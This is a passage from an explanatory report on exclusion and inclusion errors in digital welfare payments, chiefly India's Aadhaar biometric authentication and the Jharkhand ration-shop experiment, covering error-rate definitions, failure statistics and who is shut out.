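# Exclusion errors and identity failures in large-scale digital cash transfer systems

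## How a digital cash transfer reaches a person, and how errors are counted

A digital cash transfer is money that a government or charity sends to a person's electronic account, rather than handing it over in cash. The account may be with a bank, a post office or a mobile phone operator. Before sending money, the payer must check that the person qualifies and is who they claim to be. Computers now do much of this checking by matching fingerprints, faces, phone numbers and database records. The World Bank's *Digital Delivery Systems for Social Protection* (2025) counts more than 865 million people in developing countries who opened their first account to receive government benefits.

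In a digital cash transfer system, an exclusion error occurs when an entitled person does not receive a benefit, and an inclusion error occurs when someone receives a benefit they have no right to. Much of the research on both comes from India, where one biometric identity system covers most of the population. Much of the rest is about mobile-phone transfers in Togo and other African countries, and pandemic relief in the United States.

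### From eligibility to cash

To receive money from PM-Kisan, India's national income support for farming families, a smallholder in Andhra Pradesh must first meet an eligibility rule about land. Programmes aimed at the poor often lack income records, so they use a proxy means test, which predicts a household's welfare from things an official can observe, such as its size or housing. An eligibility rule may leave out people it was meant for, or the data behind it may be wrong.

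The next step is enrolment, for which the farmer has to hear about the scheme, apply and produce papers. *Digital identity and social cash transfers* (Lynch, 2019) cites World Bank data showing that about a billion people had no official proof of identity in 2018. The poorest, oldest and most remote people are the most likely to lack it. People who give up at this point usually don't appear in the programme's database, which affects how errors are counted.

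Identity proofing comes next. It is the first check that applicants are who they claim to be. In India this mostly means Aadhaar, a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues to residents. According to the national auditor's report, SAI India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, an enrolment centre records a person's name, age or date of birth, gender, address, ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph of the face. UIDAI compares each new applicant with everybody already on file, a step called de-duplication, and then issues a random number. By March 2026 about 1.34 billion people held live numbers, and the system had handled more than 170 billion authentications, as the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026) reports. An authentication request contains the number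 plus a fingerprint, an iris or face image, personal details, a one-time code sent to the holder's phone, or a combination of these. Under UIDAI's *Aadhaar Authentication API Specification* (2019), the device encrypts the data at capture, the agency's server forwards it, and UIDAI compares it with the one record under that number. UIDAI then returns a digitally signed "yes" or "no", with an error code for a "no" (300 means that the biometric did not match). The answer doesn't show whether the person is poor, owns land or has already received the money. A separate service, e-KYC, returns the person's identity details.

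Proofing errors can go unnoticed. An impostor may pass with borrowed or fake documents. A labourer with worn fingers may enrol with fingerprints too poor to be of much use, because operators can force a capture through after four failed attempts. UIDAI adopted this procedure to avoid turning people away, but SAI India criticised it because holders whose prints later fail to match have to pay to update them.

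An official must also link the farmer's Aadhaar number to his PM-Kisan record and to a bank account, a step called seeding, which can fail because of a spelling mistake. UIDAI's own name check ignores capital letters, but its exact-match setting requires every word of the name in the order given at enrolment. In ThePrint's *Govt linked JAM to DBT but the blindspot of 'exclusion' emerged*, Aishwarya Narayanan of Dvara Research, an Indian policy institute, illustrates the result with a farmer who travels to a cash point and finds no money, learns from a local revenue officer that someone mistyped his name, and loses another day's wage correcting it. In East Godavari district, as of December 2020, Aadhaar-related errors accounted for 51 per cent of the farmers whose payments had failed, and bank-account problems for another 5.3 per cent. These figures do not show what share of all farmers went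 unpaid.

A central table called the NPCI mapper (after the National Payments Corporation of India) routes payments addressed to an Aadhaar number by linking the number to a bank account. The payment bounces if the entry is missing, and can go to an account the farmer no longer uses if the entry is out of date.

In many African countries, the money goes to a mobile money account instead. The user holds this account with a phone operator and reaches it through a SIM card, the chip that carries the phone number. A basic phone is enough. The user dials a short code, picks from a numbered menu and enters a PIN. To withdraw cash, the user visits an agent, often a shopkeeper, who exchanges the electronic money for notes. Togo paid its pandemic transfer, Novissi, in this way. Mobile money can still exclude people who lack proof of identity. By the end of 2018, some 150 governments required such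 proof from anyone who wanted to use mobile services, and Lynch gives an estimate that 456 million people risked being unable to open a mobile money account in their own names. When the money goes to a phone, the payer also cannot be sure who in the family spent it.

At some point the recipient has to authenticate, which means showing again that they are the person enrolled. PM-Kisan recipients may do this with a fingerprint at a bank agent's counter, and mobile money users do it with a PIN. *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025) acknowledges that fingerprint authentication fails for reasons including age, manual work and a lock the holder has placed on the biometrics. Authentication also fails when the user forgets the PIN or the network is down.

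Even a perfect match does not guarantee that a person gets the cash. *Understanding How Consumer Risks in Digital Social Payments*, a 2016 review of programmes in 12 countries by the financial-inclusion body CGAP, describes problems recipients had when withdrawing or spending their money. During test visits to one World Food Programme scheme in Kenya, 21 per cent of recipients could not withdraw the sum they wanted because the agent had too little cash. In 73 per cent of the visits, the agent did not let recipients key in their own PINs, though most of those recipients knew how. A voucher scheme in Nepal gave people five minutes to complete a purchase by text message, after which they had to start again.

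### Exclusion error and inclusion error as rates

Sort every household by two facts: whether it is entitled, and whether it gets the benefit. Entitled households that get it are true positives (TP), and entitled households that do not are false negatives (FN). Households that get it without being entitled are false positives (FP). Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, give the standard formulas:

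EE = FN / (TP + FN)

IE = FP / (TP + FP)

Exclusion error (EE) is the share of entitled people who do not receive the transfer, and inclusion error (IE) is the share of recipients who are not entitled to it. Because the two rates have different denominators, adding them together is not meaningful, and a programme can have a low rate of one and a high rate of the other.

Suppose a district has 200 entitled households. Of these, 160 apply, but 10 applications fail because of mismatched names, leaving 150 households on the list. In a given month, 144 of them collect their money and six cannot because their fingerprints are not accepted. Another 36 households collect without being entitled. The exclusion error is the share of entitled households that do not collect, 56 / 200, or 28 per cent. The inclusion error is the share of collecting households that are not entitled, 36 / 180, or 20 per cent.

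An official could report a figure lower than 28 per cent without paying anyone else, by changing the base of the calculation. Suppose that 120 of the listed households match on the first try, 24 match on the second, and the remaining six give up after four failed tries each. That makes 192 attempts, of which 48, or 25 per cent, fail.

| Base of the rate | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All entitled households | 56 of 200 | 28% |
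| Entitled households that applied | 16 of 160 | 10% |
| Entitled households on the list | 6 of 150 | 4% |
| Fingerprint attempts by those on the list | 48 of 192 | 25% |

All four rates are correct, but only the first is the exclusion error. It is the hardest to obtain because it requires a survey of people of whom the programme has no record. Administrative data usually cover only the rates from the third row down. For example, in India's nutrition programme for mothers and small children, nearly 98 per cent of beneficiaries had completed identity and face checks by June 2026, according to The South First's *Poshan Tracker*, but the ministry gave no figures for people who received food late or not at all because of the checks.

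The exclusion error rate also depends on who counts as "entitled". Gonzales Martinez and Cooray use poor households as the denominator, as most studies of targeting do, so a poor family that the eligibility rule leaves out counts as an exclusion error. Under a legal definition it would not count, because the family was never entitled to the transfer.

The size of the budget also affects both error rates. *AllotNet* (2026), which tests a model for ranking households for humanitarian aid, includes 2016 data from Kismayo, Somalia, in which 373 households were classed as poor. When aid went to the top 15 per cent of the ranking, 62 per cent of poor households were left out, and 18.5 per cent of the households on the list were not poor. Extending the list to 373 places, with the same ranking, brought both errors to 35 per cent. The two rates are always equal when there are as many places as poor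 households, because each place that goes to a household that is not poor leaves one poor household out.

### Why one threshold trades two errors

Two scans of the same finger are never identical, because skin stretches, dirt gets in, and the finger lands at a different angle. Matching software therefore computes a similarity score and accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold. A false non-match occurs when the right person scores below the threshold, and a false match occurs when the wrong person reaches it.

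Scores from genuine pairs and from impostors overlap, so a threshold that admits fewer impostors also turns away more genuine holders. If 100 genuine holders and 100 impostors were scanned, a lenient threshold might turn away two holders and admit five impostors, while a strict one might turn away eight holders and admit one impostor. To reduce both errors, an agency needs better scanners, better enrolment images, or more evidence per person, such as a second finger or an iris.

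A false rejection rate is incomplete without the rate at which the same settings accept impostors. In July 2012 STQC, the Indian government's testing directorate, tested 36 combinations of scanner and software on more than 5,000 Aadhaar holders in Delhi, and 33 of the combinations wrongly rejected 2 per cent or fewer. The test compared people only with their own records, so it did not measure how many impostors the same settings would have accepted.

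At enrolment the harm changes sides. Authentication compares a person with one record, and a false non-match shuts the genuine holder out. De-duplication compares a newcomer with every record, and there it is a *false match* that shuts a genuine person out, because the system concludes that he or she has enrolled before. The risk grows with the database. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match, the chance of at least one among N records is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Janus* (2023), a design for biometric checks in aid distribution, works this through for a single biometric sample: with p at 0.01 per cent and 10,000 people on file, 63 per cent of legitimate newcomers would be flagged as duplicates. (Fraud filters that screen millions of mostly honest claims run into related arithmetic.)

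*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) puts the error rates of the technology approved for Aadhaar at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which is low enough for authentication but much more doubtful for de-duplication. If each new enrollee were simply compared with all 1.34 billion records, even the lower rate would produce about 13,000 false matches per person. UIDAI avoids this by combining fingerprints with iris scans, checking suspected duplicates on a second vendor's system, and having staff review the remaining cases. Some duplicates still get through, and some genuine people are still refused. UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, and it told the auditor about a "whitelisting" procedure for genuine people whom de-duplication had rejected.

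### Attempts, people and months

Published success rates for Aadhaar authentication in the years around 2017 range from about 70 to 95 per cent. UIDAI told the auditor that 70 to 72 per cent of fingerprint transactions succeeded in 2016–17, rising to 74 to 76 per cent in 2019–20. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told parliament in *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018) that the biometric matched in 91.1 per cent of transactions in 2016 and 94.5 per cent in 2017. UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court in 2018 that the success rate for government services was 88 per cent. According to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*, UIDAI counted several attempts on the same day as a success if one of them worked.

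That rule alone can produce very different success rates. In the invented district, 75 per cent of attempts succeed, but 144 of the 150 households, or 96 per cent, authenticate successfully that day. UIDAI's *Authentication* page advises people to wipe the finger, clean the scanner or try another finger, so repeated attempts are normal. Counting rules may not explain all the variation in the official figures, however. The ministry's answer does not state how repeated attempts are counted, and the auditor complained that it had received no basis for UIDAI's rates.

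A log of refusals also isn't enough to calculate the false non-match rate. As the ministry pointed out, a "no" can result from impersonation, a badly placed finger or a mistyped number. Some refusals are therefore correct, and calculating the rate requires knowing who was using the machine each time.

Commentators often treat counts of failed attempts as counts of people. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* compares 20.3 million failed authentications a month with the combined population of Delhi and Mumbai. But a person who fails four times is counted four times and may still receive the money. The article's totals are also inconsistent, with 312 million biometric attempts a month in one place and about 96 million a day in another. Even when authentication fails, the Aadhaar Act entitles an eligible person to another means of identification,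 as PIB's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) restates. Attempt data cannot show how often people are given that alternative at the counter.

The count also depends on the period measured. Six failures a month among 150 households add up to 72 failures in 1,800 household-months over a year, or 4 per cent. If the same six households are affected every month, 4 per cent of households lose a whole year's support. If different households are affected each time, 48 per cent lose one month's support. The hardship differs even though the monthly rate is the same. Studies that count everyone who ever lost access can therefore report much larger numbers than studies of a typical month, even when both are accurate.

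### Bad rules, failed checks and theft

Identity systems do not cause all exclusion. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) cites an estimate that only 30 per cent of India's poor used the Public Distribution System, the national network of subsidised grain shops, in 2004–05. That is an exclusion error of 70 per cent, some years before anyone had an Aadhaar number. Part of it arose because officials had not classed poor families as poor, a problem that better fingerprint readers would not have fixed.

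The error formulas do not count theft by intermediaries. An agent who identifies a recipient correctly but hands over less than is due commits quantity fraud, yet the household still counts as a true positive. CGAP cites a survey in which 13 per cent of Indian recipients reported paying a bribe to get their money, and a Kenyan scheme in which shops initially charged 72 per cent of card-paying recipients extra fees or higher prices.

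Researchers measure such losses as leakage, the value a government pays out minus the value that intended recipients receive. (Some writers, including Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, use the word for inclusion error.) Suppose each of the 180 entries that pay out in the invented district is worth 1,000 rupees, and agents skim 50 rupees from each of the 144 entitled households. Of the 36 wrongly paid entries, 30 are real families above the income limit and six are ghost beneficiaries, names with no living, entitled person behind them. Of the 180,000 rupees paid out, 30,000 then goes to the better-off families, 6,000 to whoever collects for the ghosts and 7,200 to the agents, so leakage is 43,200 rupees, or 24 per cent. A flawless identity check would recover the 6,000, but the better-off families would stay on the list because they are who they claim to be, and the agents could go on skimming.

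This section covers food rations as well as cash because both use the same identity systems. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication of 800M ration beneficiaries underway* describes Aadhaar-linked ration cards, e-KYC and electronic sales machines in grain shops, for a programme that serves some 800 million people. The best experimental evidence also comes from rations. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) used large randomised and natural experiments in Jharkhand to study stricter biometric checks. They found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Ration dealers hold the grain and can sell what they do not hand out, so the findings about theft apply less readily to bank and phone payments than the findings about fingerprints do.

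## Biometric checks at the point of collection

In Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, licensed dealers sell subsidised grain from their shops every month. Before 2016, a family showed a paper ration card and the dealer recorded the sale in his own ledger. The state then began installing an electronic sales machine with a fingerprint scanner in each shop. A household now had to obtain an Aadhaar number, link it to the ration card and scan a finger at every collection. If the machine rejected the finger three times, the only fallback was a one-time code sent to a mobile phone, which people without a phone could not use.

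Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state government to randomise the order in which areas got the machines. The 87 treated sub-districts got them about nine months before the 45 control sub-districts. The researchers followed a panel of 3,840 households, sampled to represent 15.1 million people, and measured leakage as the difference between the grain sent to their shops, according to government records, and what the households received. They needed both sources to detect any saving to the government and any loss to families that contributed to it.

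### The fingerprint requirement alone

The machines did not reduce leakage, but they raised the cost of collecting rations by 17 per cent because people made more trips that ended without grain. The share of people who received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, which would be about 360,000 people across the population that the sample represents. This last estimate is somewhat uncertain because its p-value is below 0.1, meaning that if the requirement had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in ten, while researchers usually look for less than one in twenty.

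Losses were far larger among households that had not linked their ration cards to their ID numbers by the time the machines arrived. Their problem arose before the fingerprint scan, so a better scanner would not have helped them.

Identity fraud was a small part of the problem, which helps explain why theft did not fall. The economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi point out in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, from the same data, that by early 2017 leakage in the control areas was already down to about 20 per cent and no more than 3 per cent of ration cards were fake. Most theft took one of two forms. A dealer could commit quantity fraud by weighing out 18 kilograms and recording 20, which no identity check prevents. Or he could record a sale to somebody who had received nothing. The machine should make that harder, since a sale now requires a fingerprint, but the state kept sending every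 shop its full allotment regardless of recorded sales. The dealer therefore kept any grain not recorded as sold, and could still sell it.

In an October 2020 reply to their critics, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar report that dealers in the treated areas expected the bribe for a ration-shop licence to fall to about 22,800 rupees, against 81,200 in the control areas. People pay these bribes partly because a licence lets them divert grain, so the 72 per cent drop suggests that dealers expected to make less money from diversion.

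### Reconciliation

In July 2017 the state introduced reconciliation in treated and control areas at the same time. Under this policy, it reduced each shop's next grain delivery by the stock the shop still held according to the machines' records.

In a hypothetical example, a shop's customers are entitled to 7,700 kilograms a month, but the machine records only 7,000 kilograms going out. The state would keep sending 7,700 kilograms under the old rule, but under reconciliation it subtracts the stock the shop should still have. After two months with the machine, as in the control areas, that stock is 1,400 kilograms, so the next delivery is 6,300. After 11 months, as in the treated areas, it is 7,700 kilograms, so the shop receives nothing for a month.

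Drèze and colleagues report that by the end of June 2017, the average dealer in the treated areas had more than 7,700 kilograms of undistributed grain on record, roughly a month's supply. Many dealers no longer had the grain. Some had sold it, and some of it may have gone to customers whose fingerprints the scanner failed to read, but nobody could tell from the records which had happened.

Deliveries fell by 19 per cent in the control areas and 37 per cent in the treated areas. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that beneficiaries bore 22 per cent of the fall in the control areas and 34 per cent in the treated areas, and that the rest was a reduction in leakage. For every 100 kilograms the state had been sending, beneficiaries lost about 4 kilograms in the control areas and nearly 13 in the treated areas.

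Dealers could easily pass the loss on to their customers. The state tied each ration card to one shop, so a family that got nothing could not go to another, and it could hardly check how much grain had been delivered. Some dealers told customers, sometimes truthfully, that no grain had come that month. Others gave every customer less than the full ration. Dealers could also now threaten that there would be no grain at all the next month unless customers signed for the full ration and accepted less.

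Reconciliation also took away a dealer's reason to be lenient. Before July 2017 he could give rice to an old woman with worn fingerprints at the state's expense. Afterwards every kilogram he gave her without a successful scan came off his next delivery. (There was one pull in the other direction. A dealer now needed his customers' fingerprints to get restocked, so he had less to gain from sending them home.)

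Drèze and colleagues quote a figure from the study that an additional 1.6 million people in the treated areas received no rations in the first month. Some 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries, or 10 to 13 per cent of the population that the sample represents, lost access at some point during the reforms. This total includes people who missed their rations in only a single chaotic month.

The estimates rest on different kinds of comparison:

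| Finding | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage under the fingerprint requirement alone | No fall | Randomised |
| Cost of collecting rations | Up 17% | Randomised |
| People receiving nothing | Up 2.4 percentage points | Randomised |
| Expected bribe for a shop licence | Down 72% | Randomised |
| Fall in deliveries when reconciliation began | 19% in control areas, 37% in treated areas | Not randomised: before against after |
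| Extra fall in treated areas | 18 percentage points | Randomised |
| Reconciliation from a zero opening balance | Less leakage, no significant harm to families | Estimated, using the randomised timing |

Reconciliation started everywhere in the same month, so no area could serve as a control. The researchers instead compared grain with sugar, salt and kerosene, which ration shops also sold but the state did not reconcile. Those goods showed no similar drop in July 2017. It is hard to think of another cause that would have affected grain in that month, and affected it most in the shops with the longest electronic records.

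### "Pain without gain"

Before the experiment's results came out, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi had already concluded that the fingerprint requirement caused "pain without gain". They and Nazar Khalid had surveyed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages of Jharkhand in June 2017, and concluded that the requirement did little to reduce theft and excluded widows, old people and manual workers. Muralidharan and colleagues say there is no disagreement about the requirement itself. The dispute, carried on in three articles on the website Ideas for India in late 2020, was about reconciliation.

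Part of the criticism was that Muralidharan and colleagues had written in newspaper articles and a tweet that leakage fell, without mentioning that this result did not come from the randomised part of the study. They replied that they trusted the two kinds of evidence equally, but accepted that they should have distinguished between them.

The more important disagreement was about how to interpret the fall in leakage. Drèze and colleagues describe it as a temporary recovery of grain that dealers had already stolen. The study's figures give this some support. The machines had made no difference to leakage before July 2017, so assume it was about 20 kilograms in every 100 in the treated areas, as in the control areas. Deliveries then fell by 37 kilograms and families received nearly 13 fewer, so leakage fell by about 24, slightly more than the original 20. The arithmetic is rough, but it implies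 that dealers handed out about as much grain as they received that month, or a little more. To hand out more, they must have drawn on old stock or bought grain, which no shop can do for long.

The policy's effects had largely faded within three months, after dealers and beneficiaries complained and officials granted exemptions. The state dropped the policy after four months. From the second month, many dealers had negative grain stocks on record, which is physically impossible and means that the state was no longer enforcing its own rule. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore prefer the first month as a guide to what a steady policy would do. Beneficiaries bore 34 per cent of the reduction in that month, but 49 per cent over the full four months.

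The experimenters estimated what reconciliation would have done if the state had not tried to collect on old stock. Random assignment had given some shops an opening balance of 11 months of recorded stock and others two, so they measured how the damage grew with the balance and extrapolated to zero. They estimated that leakage would still have fallen, though by less, and that families would not have lost grain on average. This suggests that most of the harm came from holding dealers to 11 months of recorded stock on a single day.

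Drèze and colleagues call the exercise speculative and its data noisy. The complaint about method seems overstated, since a lottery decided which shops had the larger balances. But no shop in the study began with a zero balance, so the estimate describes a situation that nobody observed. The estimate also assumes that nine more months with the machines affected families during reconciliation only through the recorded stock. Dealers and customers may have learned other things, such as how to get a clean scan or how to bypass it. The state brought reconciliation back in August 2018, after the study had ended, and neither team measured what happened.

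The cause of the harm is disputed. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the way the state managed the change did more harm than the technology. They found no sign that the fingerprint requirement did more damage where the data connection was poor, or where shops had to work online. They also contrast Jharkhand with their earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh, where biometric payment cards reduced leakage and recipients were better off. The Andhra Pradesh government aimed to improve the service and let staff override a failed check, whereas Jharkhand aimed to save money and in practice had no such override.

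The connectivity result does not settle much, because a good signal does not help someone whose fingerprints are too worn to scan. The comparison between the two states is more persuasive, but they also differed in programme, technology and politics, and the generous override in one and the harsh regime in the other were not randomly assigned. Both sides agree that reconciliation needs a trustworthy record of sales, and that an offline smart card could provide one without a live query to a central database.

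In their last comment, in November 2020, Drèze and colleagues ask for convincing evidence, experimental or not, of a sustained fall in leakage. They say the study contains none, and on that narrow point they are right. They also observe that it is odd to promise a better-run reform to people who live under the government that ran the last one. An adviser to the state might recommend new uses of Aadhaar, such as letting migrants collect rations anywhere in the country, provided that the state takes more care next time, but someone advising the beneficiaries might tell them to expect the same problems again.

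### How often the check fails

The experiment measured who went without grain but did not isolate how often scanners reject legitimate recipients. Data on those rejections come from administrative sources.

*Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) covers every ration card used in the state between 1 and 16 December 2017. Of the 3.77 million cards, 94,030 (2.5 per cent) failed authentication. The rate was about twice as high in the districts of YSR Kadapa (5.2 per cent) and Vizianagaram (5.1 per cent). Around 92 per cent of the failures were biometric mismatches, and the rest had causes such as an invalid Aadhaar number or missing biometric data. The error code did not show whether a mismatch came from a dirty scanner, a badly placed finger or a worn print, so neither the customer nor the dealer knew what to fix.

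This is close to the 2.4-point rise in exclusion in Jharkhand, but only by coincidence. The Jharkhand figure counts people who got no grain, many of them because their card was unseeded. The Andhra Pradesh figure counts cards that failed at the machine during half a month, and some of those households may have collected later or by another route.

When India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar law in September 2018, its judgment mentioned a failure rate of 0.232 per cent, according to Frontline's *Regime of rejection* (2018). But the judgment, *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018), also reproduces a table in which UIDAI gives national failure rates of 6.00 per cent for fingerprints and 8.54 per cent for irises. The table counts people, and 37 million of the 616 million who had used a fingerprint had failed, compared with the 1.4 million expected at a rate of 0.232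 per cent.

Khera noticed the mismatch at once, and in Chinmaya IAS's *The benefits being projected in Aadhaar’s name*, a reprint of her newspaper article, she traces the lower failure rate, 0.232 per cent, to UIDAI's claim of 99.76 per cent "biometric accuracy". That figure cannot be the success rate at a ration shop. UIDAI's own fingerprint trial in rural areas, which the Supreme Court of India also describes, reached 96.5 per cent with a person's best finger and 99.3 per cent with two fingers. Even with two fingers, the failure rate under trial conditions was three times as high as 0.232 per cent.

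The other rates are easier to reconcile with one another. A household can send a different member to the shop, and each of them can try several fingers, so a rate per card should come out below a rate per person. Counting failed attempts pushes the figure up again:

| Failure rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.232% | Not a rate at the counter; apparently the complement of a claimed "accuracy" |
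| 0.7% to 3.5% | People in UIDAI's 2012 rural trial, with two fingers or one |
| 2.5% | Ration cards used in Andhra Pradesh, 1–16 December 2017 |
| 6.00% | People in India who had used a fingerprint, as UIDAI told the court in 2018 |
| 8.54% | People in India who had used an iris scan, from the same table |
| 12% | Authentications for government services, by UIDAI's count in 2018 |

UIDAI did not define "failed" in its table for the court. The 37 million may be people who failed at least once, most of whom probably succeeded on another try, or people who never succeeded, which would be alarming. Frontline also cites a government Economic Survey that put authentication failures at 49 per cent in Jharkhand and 37 per cent in Rajasthan. These are more plausibly shares of attempts than of people who went hungry, because the experiment in Jharkhand would otherwise have found a much larger effect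 than 2.4 points.

The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time* reports from UIDAI's own slides that the failure rate for government services was only 3.6 per cent in 2013, five years before the 12 per cent figure. The government made Aadhaar compulsory for many benefits in those years, so later checks may have involved more people with poor fingerprints and more shops with poor machines. UIDAI has not published anything that would test this explanation.

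UIDAI's lawyers and officials responded to all such figures by arguing that a failed check does not mean a refused benefit, since the law requires an alternative. But UIDAI issued its circular on exemptions on 24 October 2017, according to Khera, when the reconciliation in Jharkhand was almost over.

Recent official figures are scarcer than older ones. When an MP asked for studies of the error rate in 2018, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Error Rate of Aadhaar Biometric Authentication* (2018) cited pilot tests from 2012, which reported 98 per cent accuracy for fingerprints and 99 per cent for irises. In August 2025 another MP asked whether anyone had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries lost benefits because of failed checks. The ministry listed causes and remedies but cited no survey or rate. Its answer of March 2026 is no more specific.

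The most recent national estimate comes from a commentary article in Policy Circle, which gives a failure rate of 6.5 per cent and says that success rates have stayed between 93.5 and 95 per cent for over a decade. This is in line with the ministry's figures for 2016 and 2017, but the article is a weak source because its totals are inconsistent.

UIDAI cannot produce the most important figure, the rate at which authentication fails when people collect benefits, because it cannot tell a pensioner's failed collection from a failed bank login. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (2026) confirms that UIDAI does not record the purpose of an authentication. UIDAI also told the Supreme Court of India that it could not give failure rates by state because it does not track where an authentication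 takes place. Not recording these details protects privacy. The national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG, called SAI India in the previous section), also found that UIDAI had no system for analysing why authentications fail.

State food departments could fill part of the gap, since they know which shop a request came from and whether anyone later collected grain on the card. From January 2017, the workers' organisation Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (MKSS) repeatedly asked the state of Rajasthan to publish a monthly list of people who had tried the scanner and gone home without rations. Frontline reports that the state had not produced the list by late 2018.

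### Whose fingers fail

UIDAI's 2012 trial found that a fingerprint could authenticate 98.13 per cent of the population. If the remaining 1.87 per cent were spread evenly, about 15 million of the 800 million people who receive rations could never authenticate this way. Most of them have relatives who can scan a finger for the household, but a widow among them who lives alone has no one to do this, so she fails every month.

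Official evidence on old people in general is thin. UIDAI told the Supreme Court of India that it had seen "slightly higher" fingerprint failure among people over 70, but that there was no conclusive evidence that age had an effect. It has not published failure rates by age. Reporters visiting villages describe a more serious problem. The Wire reports that Bonjh Hembrom, an 88-year-old farmer in Jharkhand, left his ration shop without grain after several failed scans. The dealer there said he saw several such failures a month, especially among the village's elders. He would clean their fingers with hand sanitiser and try each one. In Odisha, Sukra Oram, who was in her eighties, could no longer straighten her fingers enough to lay them on the scanner. She received neither rations nor her pension in the last 16 months of her life.

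Manual workers have similar trouble earlier in life. An activist told Frontline that scanners in Delhi rejected men who iron clothes with coal-heated irons, because the coal had stained their fingers. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that in 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called for a review of UIDAI after hearing that failure rates were high enough to shut eligible people out of welfare.

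Leprosy can leave a person with no fingers to scan. The court asked UIDAI about such cases in 2018, and UIDAI replied that a person with leprosy can use an iris scan, then a code sent to a mobile phone if that fails, and finally whatever exception procedure the agency provides. In July 2026 the Marathi newspaper Deshonnati described Ganpat Shrimangale, a 70-year-old in Maharashtra who had lost all his fingers to the disease. He could not complete Aadhaar verification, and his pension had stopped three years earlier.

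Journalists and campaigners had reason to seek out these individual cases, which don't show how common such failures are. They do show how a failed fingerprint check can lead to a longer exclusion. MKSS found people in Rajasthan whom the state had placed on an "abeyance list" because they had drawn no rations since the machines arrived. One of them, a widow named Ganga Devi, had drawn none because her fingerprints did not match. To get her grain back, she had to explain to a magistrate's office why she had not been collecting it.

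### Iris and face as substitutes

The government's main remedy for worn fingerprints is to check the iris or face instead. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology promotes both methods and describes face authentication as especially useful for old people and labourers.

Iris scans did slightly better than fingerprints in the 2012 pilot but clearly worse in UIDAI's 2018 table, where they failed for 8.54 per cent of people. The 2018 result may reflect who used iris scans rather than a weakness in the biometric itself. Only 10.9 million people had used them, against 616 million for fingerprints, and many may have done so because their fingerprints had already stopped working. Such people tend to be old, and eye problems are also common in old age. Devaki Bai, an 80-year-old in Delhi, told The Wire that the iris scanner stopped recognising her after cataract surgery. Her fingerprints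 had stopped working in 2022, and she went without rations for most of 2023. Many shops don't have an iris scanner.

Aadhaar holders made 193.6 million face authentications in July 2025, up from 57.7 million a year earlier, according to Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication hits all time high of 19.36 Cr transactions*. These figures measure use, and the government has published no matching failure rate. Face authentication avoids the problem of worn fingerprints, but it needs a smartphone and a connection, and it creates difficulties for different people. In April 2025, the Supreme Court declared a right to inclusive digital access in *Pragya Prasun*. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (2025) explains that the petitioners had lost access to essential services because they could not get through face recognition, video checks or prompts to make a gesture. Systems use such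 prompts as liveness checks, to detect photographs held up to the camera, but people with facial injuries, poor sight or restricted movement may be unable to comply.

All biometrics also change with age, so the stored copies need renewal. Children must update theirs at five and fifteen, and UIDAI has a backlog of about 170 million updates that it plans to clear over five years. ThePrint's *As UIDAI’s budget falls to a fourth of funds sought* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee, after reviewing UIDAI's finances, recommended that any expansion of direct benefit transfers be "aligned with authentication reliability". Without a published failure rate for welfare payments, it's unclear how a ministry would follow that advice.

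A state could also check people less often. Madhya Pradesh designed a scheme in which an agency with no link to the ration shops would authenticate each household once a year and give it bar-coded coupons to exchange for grain. Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn’t exclude* notes that the agency's commission would have risen with the number of households it served, giving it good reason to keep trying when a fingerprint was difficult to scan. Each household would risk a failed scan once a year instead of twelve times, away from any dealer with an interest in the result, and the state could still use the redeemed coupons to track how much grain each shop had given out. The state government abandoned the plan just before its launch.

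## Deleted names and payments that go astray

People can be excluded in a database weeks before anybody notices, whereas someone rejected by a fingerprint scanner knows at once. An official may delete a person's record after mistaking them for a ghost beneficiary. Two records of the same person may fail to match because the names differ or because nobody has seeded (linked) the Aadhaar number. Or the government may send the money to a closed or unused account. People find out only when the money does not arrive, or when the ration dealer can't find their card on his machine.

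One of these failures often causes another. Jharkhand, for example, cancelled ration cards in bulk because it had no Aadhaar number on file for them.

### Jharkhand's cancelled ration cards

On 27 March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, announced that every ration card not linked to an Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. By then the state had declared nearly 300,000 cards invalid. In September the government listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its major achievements. Drèze and colleagues, who collected these statements, report that nobody told the cardholders. They could not establish how many cards the state cancelled, because its own totals for 2017 ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million.

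To link a card, a family needed an Aadhaar number for at least one person named on it and had to take that number to a special camp or a government office. The ration dealer, whom they saw every month, had no part in this. Families who had not linked their cards tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than those who had.

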